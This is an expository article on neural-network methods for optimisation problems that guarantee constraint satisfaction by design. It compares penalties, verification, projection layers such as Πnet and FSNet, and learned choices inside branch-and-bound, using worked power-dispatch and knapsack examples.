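# Machine learning for optimisation problems where safety is guaranteed by design

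## What is guaranteed, and what makes it a guarantee by design

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best decision that a set of rules permits. Power companies use it to decide how much each station should generate, hauliers use it to plan routes, and organ exchanges use it to match donors with patients. Over the past decade, researchers have added machine learning to optimisation methods, mainly for speed. But a neural network's output need not obey any rule. Some of these methods therefore combine the network with ordinary mathematics so that a stated property holds whatever the network outputs. Such a property is a guarantee by design. The learned component is the part of the method whose behaviour comes from training on data.

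In the notation of Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, an optimisation problem reads

$$\min_{y}\; c(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,y)\le 0 .$$

Here $x$ is the day's data, $y$ holds the variables to choose, $c$ is the objective (usually a cost) and $g$ represents the constraints. An answer is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and the feasible set $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ contains all such answers. The lowest cost in this set is $\Phi(x)$, and the optimality gap of a feasible answer is $c(x,y)-\Phi(x)$, often given as a percentage of $\Phi(x)$. The variables, objective, constraints and data together form the problem model.

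Take two generators that must together supply 100 MW. The first can produce up to 80 MW at 20 dollars per MWh, the second up to 60 MW at 30 dollars. With outputs $p_1$ and $p_2$, the problem is

$$\min\; 20p_1+30p_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1+p_2=100,\;\; 0\le p_1\le 80,\;\; 0\le p_2\le 60 .$$

The cheap generator should run at full capacity, so the best answer is (80, 20), which costs 2,200 dollars an hour. The feasible set is the line segment from (80, 20) to (40, 60). The answer (40, 60) costs 2,600 dollars an hour, an optimality gap of 18%. The answer (78, 19) costs 2,130 dollars an hour, less than the optimum, because it leaves 3 MW of demand unserved. That makes it infeasible, and costs are only worth comparing between feasible answers.

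Two generators can be dispatched without a neural network, but the real version of the problem, economic dispatch, is harder to solve quickly. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) explains that US grid operators solve it every five minutes on equipment that changes slowly, so each instance closely resembles thousands of earlier ones. A neural network can learn the mapping from demand to dispatch, and the trained network is called an optimisation proxy. On a test grid with 30,000 nodes, a commercial solver needed 4.7 seconds per instance, while a proxy on a graphics processor answered 256 instances in about 12 milliseconds. The difference matters most for risk assessment, where an operator would want to simulate thousands of possible courses of the next 24 hours. Each simulation takes 288 dispatches, which is about 15 minutes with the solver and 5 seconds with the proxy. *Real-Time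 Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (Zhu, Xu and Sun, 2026) makes a similar case for local power grids with much renewable generation, and its method turns an infeasible neural network output into a feasible one in about a millisecond.

### A statement about every output

A guarantee by design has the form "for every output of the learned component, property P holds, given assumptions A". Write $u$ for whatever the learned component outputs and $T$ for the fixed remainder of the method, which turns $u$ into an answer. Then

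$$A(x)\;\Longrightarrow\;\forall u:\; P\big(x,\,T(x,u)\big).$$

We can do this for the two generators by squashing the network's output, which can be any real number, into a value $s$ between 0 and 1 and setting $p_1=40+40s$ and $p_2=60-40s$. For every $s$, both generators stay within their limits and their outputs add up to 100. The dispatch is therefore feasible even if the network is untrained or was trained on corrupted data.

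If demand varies, the guarantee assumes that it stays between 0 and 140 MW. For a demand $d$, the first generator must produce between $\max(0,d-60)$ and $\min(80,d)$, and that range is empty outside those limits. At 150 MW, for example, no method can return a feasible answer. The guarantee also assumes that the first generator can deliver 80 MW today, which is easier to overlook. If the generator can't, the theorem still holds for the problem model, but there may still be a blackout.

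*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) expresses the feasibility of a proxy as a condition on all inputs, for a network with given weights. A guarantee by design is stronger because the condition holds for every possible setting of the weights, and so still holds after retraining.

Published guarantees differ in P and A. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network's output with the nearest feasible point. It assumes that the feasible set is not empty and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest point is computed by an iteration that in practice stops early. The equality constraints then hold up to rounding, but the inequalities hold only to a tolerance that shrinks with more iterations. For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++*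 (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) proves satisfaction "to arbitrary tolerance" under certain regularity conditions. Both guarantees are by design, but anyone relying on either needs to check what tolerance it allows.

### Penalties, verification and statistical bounds

Other ways of making a learned method respect constraints give weaker or more conditional assurances. They differ most clearly in what holds for untested inputs.

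| Approach | What holds for a new input |
|---|---|
| Penalty during training | Nothing certain, though violations tend to be smaller |
| Verification after training | The property, if the input lies in the verified range and the weights are unchanged |
| Statistical guarantee | The property with a stated probability, if the statistical assumptions hold |
| Guarantee by design | The property, for any weights, if the assumptions hold |

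A penalty adds a charge for broken constraints to the training loss. Suppose that for the two generators the charge is $\lambda$ dollars per MWh of mismatch with demand. At $\lambda=15$ it is cheapest to generate nothing and pay 1,500 dollars. At $\lambda=25$ the cheapest option leaves the second generator off and 20 MW of demand unserved, at a total cost of 2,100 dollars. The minimum is at (80, 20) only when $\lambda$ is above 30, and even then a network that has learned the pattern well may output (79.6, 19.9), which is half a megawatt short. The feasible set here is a line in a plane, so a network with two free outputs will almost never land exactly on it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes more generally that in high dimensions the feasible set can fill a negligible share of the surrounding space.

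Van Hentenryck reports that penalties reduce violations, sometimes substantially, but the resulting models almost always violate constraints on unseen instances. In his comparison on six grids, a plain network without a repair step matched supply to demand in 0% of test cases on every grid. DC3, which takes a fixed number of corrective steps after the network's output, did so in 5 to 7% of cases on the French grid and 62 to 69% on the largest grid, though its remaining violations were small. Penalties are still useful because they apply to almost any constraint. They are also easy to implement, which *CG4AI* (2026) acknowledges while criticising them.

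Verification takes one trained network and tries to prove a property of it. In the formulation of Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, the claim is that every input meeting a precondition leads to an output meeting a postcondition. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to cost. Their proxies are feasible by construction, and they search for the demand pattern on which a given proxy has its largest optimality gap:

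$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\; c\big(x,f_\theta(x)\big)-\Phi(x),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the proxy with its weights fixed at $\theta$ and $\mathcal{X}$ is the range of inputs under study. On a 57-node grid the search took about a second. On a 300-node grid with overall demand free to move by 5% it took nearly three hours, and every case on a 1,354-node grid ran into the six-hour limit.

Such searches often find large constraint violations. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes networks that performed satisfactorily on average on test data but had substantial worst-case violations. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) used verification results in training, on grids of up to 793 nodes, and reduced the worst violations by one to two orders of magnitude without eliminating them. The verification tools have an active community, with eight teams competing in 2025, according to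 *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). But if a proof fails, the engineer has to retrain the network and try again, and a successful proof no longer applies once the weights change. Klamkin and colleagues add that screening proxies by their worst case is too pessimistic, since it rejects a network for a few bad inputs even if it does well on nearly all the others.

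A statistical guarantee allows some failures but bounds their probability. Kwiatkowska gives the example of a robot moving through a crowd. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of error bars, puts a margin around each pedestrian's predicted path, and a shield then blocks actions that would take the robot inside that margin. The user chooses the probability of safety. *CG4AI* cites a related result from learning theory, in which Chamon and Ribeiro show that a class of models learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense stays learnable when constraints are added. How reassuring a given probability is depends on how often the system acts. At 288 dispatches a day, a 99% guarantee per dispatch allows about three failures daily.

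*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a February 2026 review by Newcomb and Ochoa, sorts 46 studies into eight categories, including both the analysis of finished networks and shields that intervene while a system runs. The label "formal methods" covers both approaches, so it is safer to distinguish them by what the proof quantifies over.

### A network built so that verification is cheap

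Design and verification can also be combined. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) aims to make a network $f$ satisfy a rule of the form "if the input meets condition $Q$, the output meets condition $R$". One such rule limits how much a forecast can change between consecutive steps. Checking a rule of this form on an ordinary deep network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles all large cases in reasonable time.

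The network consists of a large first part $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a simple output layer $g$, which forms weighted sums of those numbers. Two small auxiliary models compute a lower and an upper bound for each number, and the network clips the output of $h$ to those bounds. Whatever $h$ computes, $g$ receives a point inside the box defined by the bounds. The check therefore doesn't need to analyse $h$. It searches for an input that meets the input condition $Q$ and a point in that input's box for which the output of $g$ breaks the output condition $R$. If the auxiliary models are linear and the conditions are linear inequalities, this search takes polynomial time.

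Suppose the box is the interval from 0 to 1, the output layer computes the first generator's power as $50z+35$, and this power must not exceed 80 MW. At $z=1$ the layer gives 85, a counterexample. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes to the two weights, subtracts 2.5 from each, giving $47.5z+32.5$. If $h$ never produces a value near 1, the original weights were harmless and the correction reduced accuracy unnecessarily. The test is therefore conservative. Apart from rounding errors, it catches every possible violation, but it can also flag some that would never occur.

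Training alternates ordinary learning steps with single corrections of this kind. At the end, a full loop searches for counterexamples and adjusts the output layer until none remain. Francobaldi and Lombardi have no general proof that the loop finishes, and the guarantee does not hold if it reaches its iteration limit, but it finished for every model in their study. On synthetic regression tasks, their networks broke the rules in 0% of cases, while a baseline trained on data corrected to obey the rules broke them more than 50% of the time in the worst cases. Their method slightly reduced accuracy and roughly doubled the running time. Correcting each output afterwards also gave full guarantees, but for rules about mutually exclusive labels it slowed the network by a factor of up to $2^{13}$, roughly 8,000. They leave robust handling of floating-point error to later work.

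The guarantee is thus by design with respect to $h$, since retraining $h$ alone would leave the proof valid. For the output layer and the auxiliary bounds, the guarantee comes from verification, so changing either requires a new check.

### Six properties, each narrower than "safe"

The property P varies from method to method. Six kinds cover most of the field:

- Feasibility: the answer satisfies every constraint of the problem model. For the two generators, both stay within their limits and together produce 100 MW.
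- Exactness: the method returns a true optimum, here (80, 20), however bad the learned suggestions are. Bad suggestions can still make it slow.
- A bounded optimality gap: the cost exceeds the optimum by at most a stated amount. A 2% bound permits anything feasible up to 2,244 dollars.
- Convergence: a sequence of partly learned steps approaches a solution. Without a rate, this leaves open how many steps a useful answer takes.
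- Bounded worst-case cost: when decisions must come before the data are known, the total cost stays under a fixed multiple of what perfect foresight would have achieved.
- Staying in a safe set over time: each action keeps the system in a state from which a further acceptable action exists.

The last of these does not follow from feasibility at each moment. Suppose each generator can change its output by at most 10 MW between dispatches, and demand rises from 100 to 120 MW. The pair can reach only 110 MW from the optimal dispatch (80, 20), but can reach exactly 120 MW from (70, 30), which costs 100 dollars an hour more. A method that finds the feasible optimum for each period separately would choose (80, 20) and then be unable to meet demand in the next period.

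A feasible solution can also be far from optimal. According to Klamkin and colleagues, proxies with average optimality gaps under 1% can have worst-case gaps above 100%. The gap for the two generators cannot exceed 18%, because their worst feasible dispatch costs 18% more than the best. Real dispatch models allow larger gaps, partly because some of their limits are soft. Van Hentenryck notes that US operators treat the thermal limits of transmission lines this way, so a dispatch may exceed them but incurs a high penalty in the objective. A proxy for such a model can therefore be feasible by design and still overload a line.

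## Output layers that keep every answer within the constraints

The formula that kept the two generators feasible, $p_1=40+40s$ and $p_2=60-40s$, came from working out the feasible set by hand, which isn't practical for a grid with thousands of generators and lines. Researchers have therefore designed general output layers, which apply a fixed calculation to the network's raw output $u$ to turn it into a feasible answer. The simplest add almost no computing time but handle few kinds of constraint. More general layers take longer, and many satisfy some of the constraints only approximately.

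### Squashing functions and completion

Standard network components enforce a few constraints. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, keeps a variable between a lower and an upper limit. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps it non-negative. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. But these components are hard to combine. Suppose two generators must produce 100 MW in total. If each has its own sigmoid, both stay within their limits, but their total may be anything from 0 to 140 MW. If a softmax divides the 100 MW between them, the total is right, but the first generator may get 90 MW, which is above its limit.

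Optimal answers also often lie on a limit, which a sigmoid can approach but never reach. In the formula above, a raw output of 5 gives $s\approx 0.993$ and a dispatch of (79.7, 20.3), which costs about 2,203 dollars an hour instead of the optimal 2,200.

For equality constraints, the network can predict some of the variables and the output layer can solve the equations for the rest, which is known as completion. If supply matches demand when $p_1+p_2=100$, the network can predict $p_1$ and the layer can set $p_2=100-p_1$, which satisfies the constraint for any prediction. Completion fails if the equations don't determine the remaining variables. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives the example $x\,y_1+(x-1)\,y_2=1$. At $x=0$ the equation doesn't contain $y_1$, and at $x=1$ it doesn't contain $y_2$, so neither variable can be computed from the other for every input.

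Completion also ignores the limits. A prediction of 95 MW for the first generator gives (95, 5), which is 15 MW over its limit. DC3, short for Deep Constraint Completion and Correction, was an early attempt to deal with this. Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, complete the answer and then take gradient steps that reduce the inequality violations. If $z$ is the predicted part and $\phi_x(z)$ the completed part, each step has the form that *SOMTP* (2024), a paper on robot trajectory planning, writes out:

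$$z\;\leftarrow\; z-\gamma\,\nabla_z\big\|\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g(x,y)\big)\big\|^2,\qquad y=(z,\phi_x(z)).$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.1, each step reduces the first generator's excess by a fifth. After ten steps, DC3's default number, the dispatch is (81.6, 18.4), which meets demand exactly but is still 1.6 MW over the limit. Fifty steps would bring the excess below 0.001 MW. On harder problems, the right number and size of steps are difficult to predict. Min and Azizan credit DC3 only with asymptotic convergence, and only for linear constraints. DC3 also keeps penalties for violations in its training loss, as *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) describes, so someone still has to choose the penalty weights.

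### Scaling towards an interior point

Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, avoid correction steps altogether. Before training, an offline stage finds the smallest flat space that contains the feasible set, which for the two generators is the line $p_1+p_2=100$. It also finds a point $y_0$ inside the set. The network then outputs a step $v$ from that point, and the layer shortens the step if it would leave the set:

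$$y=y_0+\min\big(\|v\|,\,d(v)\big)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $d(v)$ is the distance from $y_0$ to the boundary in the direction of $v$.

Suppose $y_0$ is (60, 40) and the network outputs a step that adds 35 MW to the first generator and takes 35 MW from the second. The full step would reach (95, 5), which is outside the feasible set, so the layer shortens it to end on the boundary at (80, 20). Because the feasible set is convex, every point on the line from $y_0$ to that boundary point is feasible.

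Tordesillas and colleagues give formulas for the distance to linear constraints, convex quadratic constraints and two other convex types, so their output layer needs no iteration. Enforcing 1,000 quadratic constraints on 1,000 variables added 8 milliseconds to the network's running time. They also used the layer to keep a learned controller for a walking robot within the robot's actuator limits, in simulation and on the real machine.

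The main restriction is that the feasible set must be the same for every input. In economic dispatch, each new demand moves the line segment, and the interior point and the description of the set have to change with it. Some related methods allow changing constraints. Zhang and Sun (2025) describe one called HoP in *Feasibility-Aware Learning-to-Optimize for Wireless Resource Allocation*. The network predicts a direction and a magnitude, and a fixed transformation maps these into the feasible set.

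### Correction by a formula

HardNet allows constraints that depend on the input. For a single linear constraint $a^\top y\le b$, the nearest point that satisfies it is

$$T(u)=u-\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top u-b\big).$$

If the constraint already holds, the ReLU is zero and $u$ does not change. Otherwise the formula moves $u$ straight to the boundary. In an example by Min and Azizan, the first output must be at least as large as the second, and the formula moves (3, 5) to (4, 4).

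Several constraints of the form $b^-\le Ay\le b^+$ need a matrix version. With $A^+=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$, HardNet's correction is equivalent to

$$T(u)=u+A^+\big(\mathrm{clip}(Au,\,b^-,\,b^+)-Au\big).$$

The layer computes the constrained quantities $Au$, clips each to its permitted range, and changes $u$ so that $Au$ equals the clipped values. The new $u$ satisfies the constraints exactly if they are feasible and the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so $A$ can have no more rows than there are outputs.

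For a raw output of (95, 25), the total is 120 MW and the first generator's output is 95 MW. Clipping gives 100 and 80, and the only dispatch with those values is (80, 20). The second generator's limits would need a third row, but the general formula allows only two rows for two outputs. Here we can avoid the third row by restricting the first generator to between 40 and 80 MW, which has the same effect. This no longer works with three or more generators. Even a basic dispatch problem with $n$ generators then needs $n$ rows for their limits and another for the demand equation, which is one more than the formula allows.

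A special-purpose formula can do better on such a problem. After clipping each generator to its limits, we can scale all the outputs down by the same factor if there is too much power. Clipping changes (95, 25) to (80, 25), and scaling then gives about (76.2, 23.8), which is feasible. If there is too little power, we can raise every generator by the same fraction of its spare capacity. This works for any number of generators, but it no longer guarantees a feasible answer if we add limits on transmission lines.

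A layer could also satisfy the constraints and still be useless, for example by returning the same safe answer every time. Min and Azizan rule this out for HardNet by proving that networks with their layer can approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints. The proof guarantees that such an approximation exists, but training may still fail to find it.

### Projection onto the feasible set

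Pinet's correction, the nearest feasible point, is known as the orthogonal projection:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal Y(x)}(u)=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal Y(x)}\|y-u\|^2 .$$

If the feasible set is closed, convex and not empty, exactly one feasible point is closest to the raw output. Computing this point, called the projection, is harder than correcting each constraint in turn. For the raw output (95, 25), subtracting 10 MW from each generator meets demand but gives (85, 15), which breaks the first generator's limit. Clipping the first generator to its limit then gives (80, 15), which is 5 MW short of demand. The projection is (80, 20).

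That happens to be the cheapest dispatch, but projection does not depend on cost, so the model has to learn to produce low-cost dispatches during training. For example, the raw output (70, 40) projects to (65, 35), which is feasible but costs 2,350 dollars an hour, about 7% more than the optimum.

Grontas and colleagues compute the projection in Πnet, as Pinet is also written, by splitting the feasible set into two sets that are each easy to project onto. Suppose the constraints are $Ey=q$ and $b^-\le Cy\le b^+$. The layer introduces extra variables $w=Cy$, which turns them into

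$$\mathcal A=\{(y,w): Ey=q,\; Cy-w=0\},\qquad \mathcal K=\{(y,w): b^-\le w\le b^+\}.$$

The set $\mathcal A$ is affine, meaning it is defined by linear equations. Once the layer has factorised these equations, projecting onto $\mathcal A$ takes one matrix multiplication. The set $\mathcal K$ is a box, so projecting onto it only requires clipping. The box can include limits on individual variables directly, so the two generators need no extra variables.

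The layer then alternates between the two sets with the Douglas-Rachford algorithm, a standard method for problems that split into two easy parts. It keeps a working point $s$, which has one part for $y$ and one for $w$. Each iteration computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{k+1}&=\Pi_{\mathcal A}(s_k),\\
t_{k+1}&=\left(\Pi_{\mathcal K_1}\!\left(\frac{2z^{y}_{k+1}-s^{y}_k+2\sigma u}{1+2\sigma}\right),\;\Pi_{\mathcal K_2}\big(2z^{w}_{k+1}-s^{w}_k\big)\right),\\
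s_{k+1}&=s_k+\omega\,(t_{k+1}-z_{k+1}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathcal K_1$ and $\mathcal K_2$ are the parts of the box for $y$ and $w$, $\sigma>0$ sets how strongly the raw output influences the result, and $\omega$, between 0 and 2, sets the step length. The first line enforces the equations and the second the limits. The third line, which simple shifting and clipping lacks, adjusts the working point by the remaining difference between their results.

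For the generators, take $\sigma=\tfrac12$ and $\omega=1$ and start at the raw output (95, 25).

| Iteration | $z$: meets demand | $t$: respects the limits | New working point $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 15) | (80, 15) | (90, 25) |
| 2 | (82.5, 17.5) | (80, 17.5) | (87.5, 25) |
| 3 | (81.25, 18.75) | (80, 18.75) | (86.25, 25) |

The first iteration repeats the failed attempt above. After that, the first generator's excess halves each time, and by the fourteenth iteration it is below 0.001 MW.

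### Stopping after finitely many iterations

Πnet satisfies the inequalities only to within a tolerance because it returns $z$ after a set number of iterations. In this example, returning $t$ would respect the limits exactly but miss demand slightly. An operator who can't accept any excess could stop at a tolerance of 0.01 MW and set the layer's limit to 79.99 MW, which costs 10 cents an hour here.

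Grontas and colleagues prove convergence if $\mathcal A$ meets the relative interior of $\mathcal K$, roughly the set without its edge. For linear constraints, a nonempty feasible set is enough, and the number of iterations needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For general convex sets, it can grow like $1/\varepsilon$.

These rates don't give a single number of iterations that is enough for every raw output. With the settings above, a raw output of (1000, 25) reaches (90, 10) at the second iteration and is still there, 10 MW over the limit, at the fortieth. A trained network is unlikely to output 1,000 MW, but a guarantee for every output has to cover that case. The layer can instead iterate until the violation is below a set tolerance, but its running time then varies.

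Grontas and colleagues found that good scaling of the equations before the iterations begin makes a large difference. On their largest problem with a non-convex cost, automatic tuning alone set the number of iterations to 350. Adding scaling reduced this to 50 and cut the time for a batch of 1,024 instances from 1.9 to 0.28 seconds.

### Training through the projection

The network can learn to account for the projection if the training loss is the cost of the projected answer. Near the raw output (70, 40), the first generator's projected output is $p_1 = 50+(u_1-u_2)/2$ and the cost is $3000-10p_1$, so the gradient of the cost is $-5$ for $u_1$ and $+5$ for $u_2$. If we adjust the raw output directly with gradient steps of size 1, it moves to (75, 35), (80, 30) and (85, 25), and the projected cost falls to 2,300, 2,250 and 2,200 dollars.

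For larger problems there is no such simple formula. Automatic differentiation could work backwards through every iteration, but it would have to store them all. Grontas and colleagues use the implicit function theorem instead, which gives the derivative of a solution from the equation that it satisfies. If $\Phi$ stands for one full iteration, the final working point satisfies $s_\infty=\Phi(s_\infty,u)$. Differentiating both sides gives

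$$\left(I-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}\right)\frac{\mathrm d s_\infty}{\mathrm d u}=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial u}.$$

Training only needs the effect on the loss. If $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $s_\infty$, the layer solves

$$\left(I-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}\right)^{\!\top}\xi=v$$

and passes $(\partial\Phi/\partial u)^\top\xi$ back to the network. An iterative solver does this approximately, in at most 25 steps by default. The matrix may not be invertible, and the layer uses its last working point in place of the exact limit, so the gradient is an approximation. In tests on two problem instances, it quickly approached a numerical estimate of the true gradient as the number of solver steps grew. An inaccurate gradient makes training worse but doesn't affect feasibility, which depends only on the forward calculation.

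Adding the projection only after training is simpler, but a network trained without it on cost alone would push both generators' outputs towards minus infinity. Grontas and colleagues tested this approach with penalties for constraint violations in the loss, on a problem with 100 variables. The average optimality gap was 2.2%, compared with 0.2% for a network trained with the layer for about the same time. More training reduced the gap to 0.07% for the network with the layer but didn't reduce it for the other network.

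Projection can also remove the gradient needed to improve a poor solution. The raw output (30, 90) projects to (40, 60), the most expensive feasible dispatch. Every raw output close to (30, 90) projects to the same point, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this instance. Other instances may still move the shared weights in a useful direction.

### Speed and accuracy on test problems

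Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on problems with linear constraints. Each problem had either 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, or ten times as many of each. Half of the problems had a convex quadratic objective, and the other half had an objective with a sine term that made it non-convex. They counted a problem as solved if the answer violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and the gap was at most 5%. Πnet met both thresholds on the vast majority of the non-convex problems.

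The table gives median times. The conventional solver is OSQP for convex costs and IPOPT for non-convex ones. OSQP runs in the mode that reuses work between similar problems.

| Problem | Instances | Conventional solver | DC3 | Πnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex cost, 100 variables | 1 | 0.6 ms | 3.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| | 1,024 | 0.62 s | 3.3 ms | 13 ms |
| Convex cost, 1,000 variables | 1 | 60 ms | 7.2 ms | 6.3 ms |
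| | 1,024 | 62 s | 35 ms | 0.28 s |
| Non-convex cost, 100 variables | 1 | 33 ms | 1.9 ms | 5.6 ms |
| | 1,024 | 42 s | 2.0 ms | 13 ms |
| Non-convex cost, 1,000 variables | 1 | 10.2 s | 1.6 ms | 6.3 ms |
| | 1,024 | about 3 hours | 25 ms | 0.28 s |

For a single small convex problem, the conventional solver is about nine times faster than Πnet and more accurate, so there is no reason to use a network. Πnet's advantage grows with the size of the problem and especially with the number of instances. On cone problems with 1,000 variables, the solver SCS took 10.7 milliseconds for one instance and Πnet took 12.2 milliseconds, but for 1,024 instances SCS took 11 seconds and Πnet took 0.9 seconds. Part of this advantage comes from hardware, since Πnet handles a whole batch in parallel on a graphics processor, while the solver's time for 1,024 instances is close to 1,024 times its time for one.

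DC3 is usually faster than Πnet, but its answers on the large problems with a non-convex cost had violations and gaps too big to be useful. Grontas and colleagues had to reduce its correction step to $10^{-8}$ to make it train. They were testing a competitor's method, but *FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025), co-written by DC3's first author, reports a similar weakness. In *FSNet*'s convex problems, DC3 handled the equality constraints well but violated inequality constraints in every problem class.

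The gaps were measured on test problems, so they don't bound the gap of a new answer. Proving the quality of a particular feasible answer requires a certificate.

### Constraints that are not convex

Many real constraints are not convex. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. The centre of a round obstacle is equally far from every point on its edge, so it has no unique nearest feasible point.

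Πnet can't represent non-convex constraints such as collision avoidance. In a demonstration with up to 15 vehicles and 3,030 variables, Grontas and colleagues used it to plan routes that obey the vehicles' dynamics and their limits on position, speed and acceleration, but they left collision avoidance to future work. A plan can therefore meet every constraint in the layer and still let two vehicles collide.

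FSNet accepts non-convex constraints but has a weaker guarantee. For equalities $h(x,y)=0$ and inequalities $g(x,y)\le0$, Nguyen and Donti define the total violation as

$$\phi(y)=\|h(x,y)\|^2+\|\mathrm{ReLU}(g(x,y))\|^2 .$$

The layer starts at the network's output and reduces $\phi$ with an ordinary optimisation method. Their theorem covers gradient descent and makes two main assumptions. The gradient of $\phi$ must not change faster than a constant $L$ allows, and $\phi$ must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

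$$\|\nabla\phi(y)\|^2\ge 2\mu\,\big(\phi(y)-\phi^\star\big)$$

for some $\mu>0$, where $\phi^\star$ is the smallest possible violation. This means that wherever the violation can still fall, the slope is steep enough to make progress. If a feasible point exists, then $\phi^\star=0$ and after $k$ steps of size $1/L$

$$\phi(y_k)\le\left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)^{k}\phi(y_0).$$

For the two generators, $L$ is 6, and one step takes (95, 25) to about (83.3, 18.3). The first generator is then 3.3 MW over its limit, and total output is 1.7 MW over demand. Unlike Πnet, FSNet generally leaves small errors in the equalities too if it stops early.

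The second assumption is hard to guarantee for non-convex constraints. For example, at the centre of a round obstacle, the violation is greatest but its gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move. Nguyen and Donti acknowledge that some of their test problems break the assumptions. They found that FSNet still performed well on these problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

If no feasible point exists, the layer still returns an answer. With a demand of 150 MW, it would approach (83.3, 63.3), which exceeds each limit by 3.3 MW and falls 3.3 MW short of demand. The remaining violation is easy to compute, so a program can reject such an answer, but this check doesn't help if the demand figure is wrong.

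FSNet's training loss adds a charge for the distance between the network's output and the corrected answer:

$$c(x,\hat y)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|u-\hat y\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the corrected answer and $\rho$ a chosen weight. This encourages outputs that need little correction. It also supplies a gradient in cases like (30, 90), where the projected cost alone supplies none.

In tests with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, FSNet's constraint violations were close to zero. Its average optimality gap on convex problems was below 0.2%. On smooth non-convex problems, it was 85 to 3,000 times faster than the conventional solver IPOPT for batches and 2.7 to 117 times faster for instances solved one at a time. It also found lower objective values on average in two of the three non-convex classes, which is possible because IPOPT may stop at a local optimum. OSQP was faster than FSNet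 on quadratic programs solved one at a time.

HardNet++ extends HardNet to nonlinear constraints $b^-\le c_x(y)\le b^+$. It replaces them with a linear approximation at the current point, takes a correction step and repeats. Repeating the original HardNet step could stall, because that step moves parallel to the boundaries of constraints that already hold. Goertzen and colleagues therefore add a damping term $\varepsilon$:

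$$y_{k+1}=y_k-J_k^\top\big(J_kJ_k^\top+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}r(y_k),$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of the constraints' derivatives and $r$ lists how far each constraint is from holding. Because of the damping, the method also no longer needs at least as many outputs as constraints.

Their theorem is similar to FSNet's. It assumes that the violation $V=\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ satisfies the same two conditions, that the constraints change at a bounded rate, and that $\varepsilon>L/2$. Under these assumptions, if a feasible point exists, $V$ shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each step.

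Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled vehicle that has to drive around an obstacle. The network produces a ten-step plan with 50 variables that must satisfy 80 constraints, and the layer runs 500 iterations. The table shows results for 100 starting positions. The optimality gap is relative to IPOPT's answer, and each violation is in the units of its constraint.

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalties only |
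|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality gap | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest optimality gap | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest violation of the vehicle dynamics | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ gives the best plans and comes closest to satisfying the obstacle constraint, but DC3 is better on the dynamics, which its completion step satisfies exactly. An error in the dynamics means the controls won't take the vehicle quite where the plan puts it, so the vehicle may not clear the obstacle even if the planned path does.

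The test also appears to fall outside the theorem. Each dynamics equation contains the difference between two consecutive positions or angles, which by itself makes $L$ at least 2, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be greater than 1, but Goertzen and colleagues used 0.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked well with 0.3, but the evidence for that is 100 test runs rather than the proof.

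## Learned choices inside exact algorithms

Many exact algorithms make thousands of choices that affect how long they run but not what they return. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list, for example, will find it whichever end they start from. If a learned component makes only choices of this kind, the method stays exact. The learned component never produces the answer, so no output layer is needed to correct it.

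The best-studied case is branch-and-bound, the standard method for solving mixed-integer linear programs. These problems have a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of their variables must be whole numbers, such as a variable that is 1 when a power station is on and 0 when it is off.

### Branch-and-bound on a small knapsack

Suppose a knapsack can carry a weight of 7 and we want to fill it with the most valuable selection from three items. Item A has value 10 and weight 5, item B has value 7 and weight 4, and item C has value 6 and weight 3. If $x$ is 1 for an item we pack and 0 for an item we leave out, the problem is

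$$\max\; 10x_A+7x_B+6x_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad 5x_A+4x_B+3x_C\le 7,\quad x_A,x_B,x_C\in\{0,1\}.$$

The best selection is B and C, worth 13. With three items we could check all eight selections, but each extra item doubles their number. Branch-and-bound avoids most of this work by repeating four steps:

1. Relax the problem by allowing fractions of items. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The best relaxed answer here is all of A and two thirds of C, worth 14.
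2. Use the relaxed value as a bound. The relaxed problem still permits every whole selection, so no selection can be worth more than 14.
3. Branch by choosing an item and creating two subproblems, one with the item packed and one without it. The subproblems are the nodes of a search tree.
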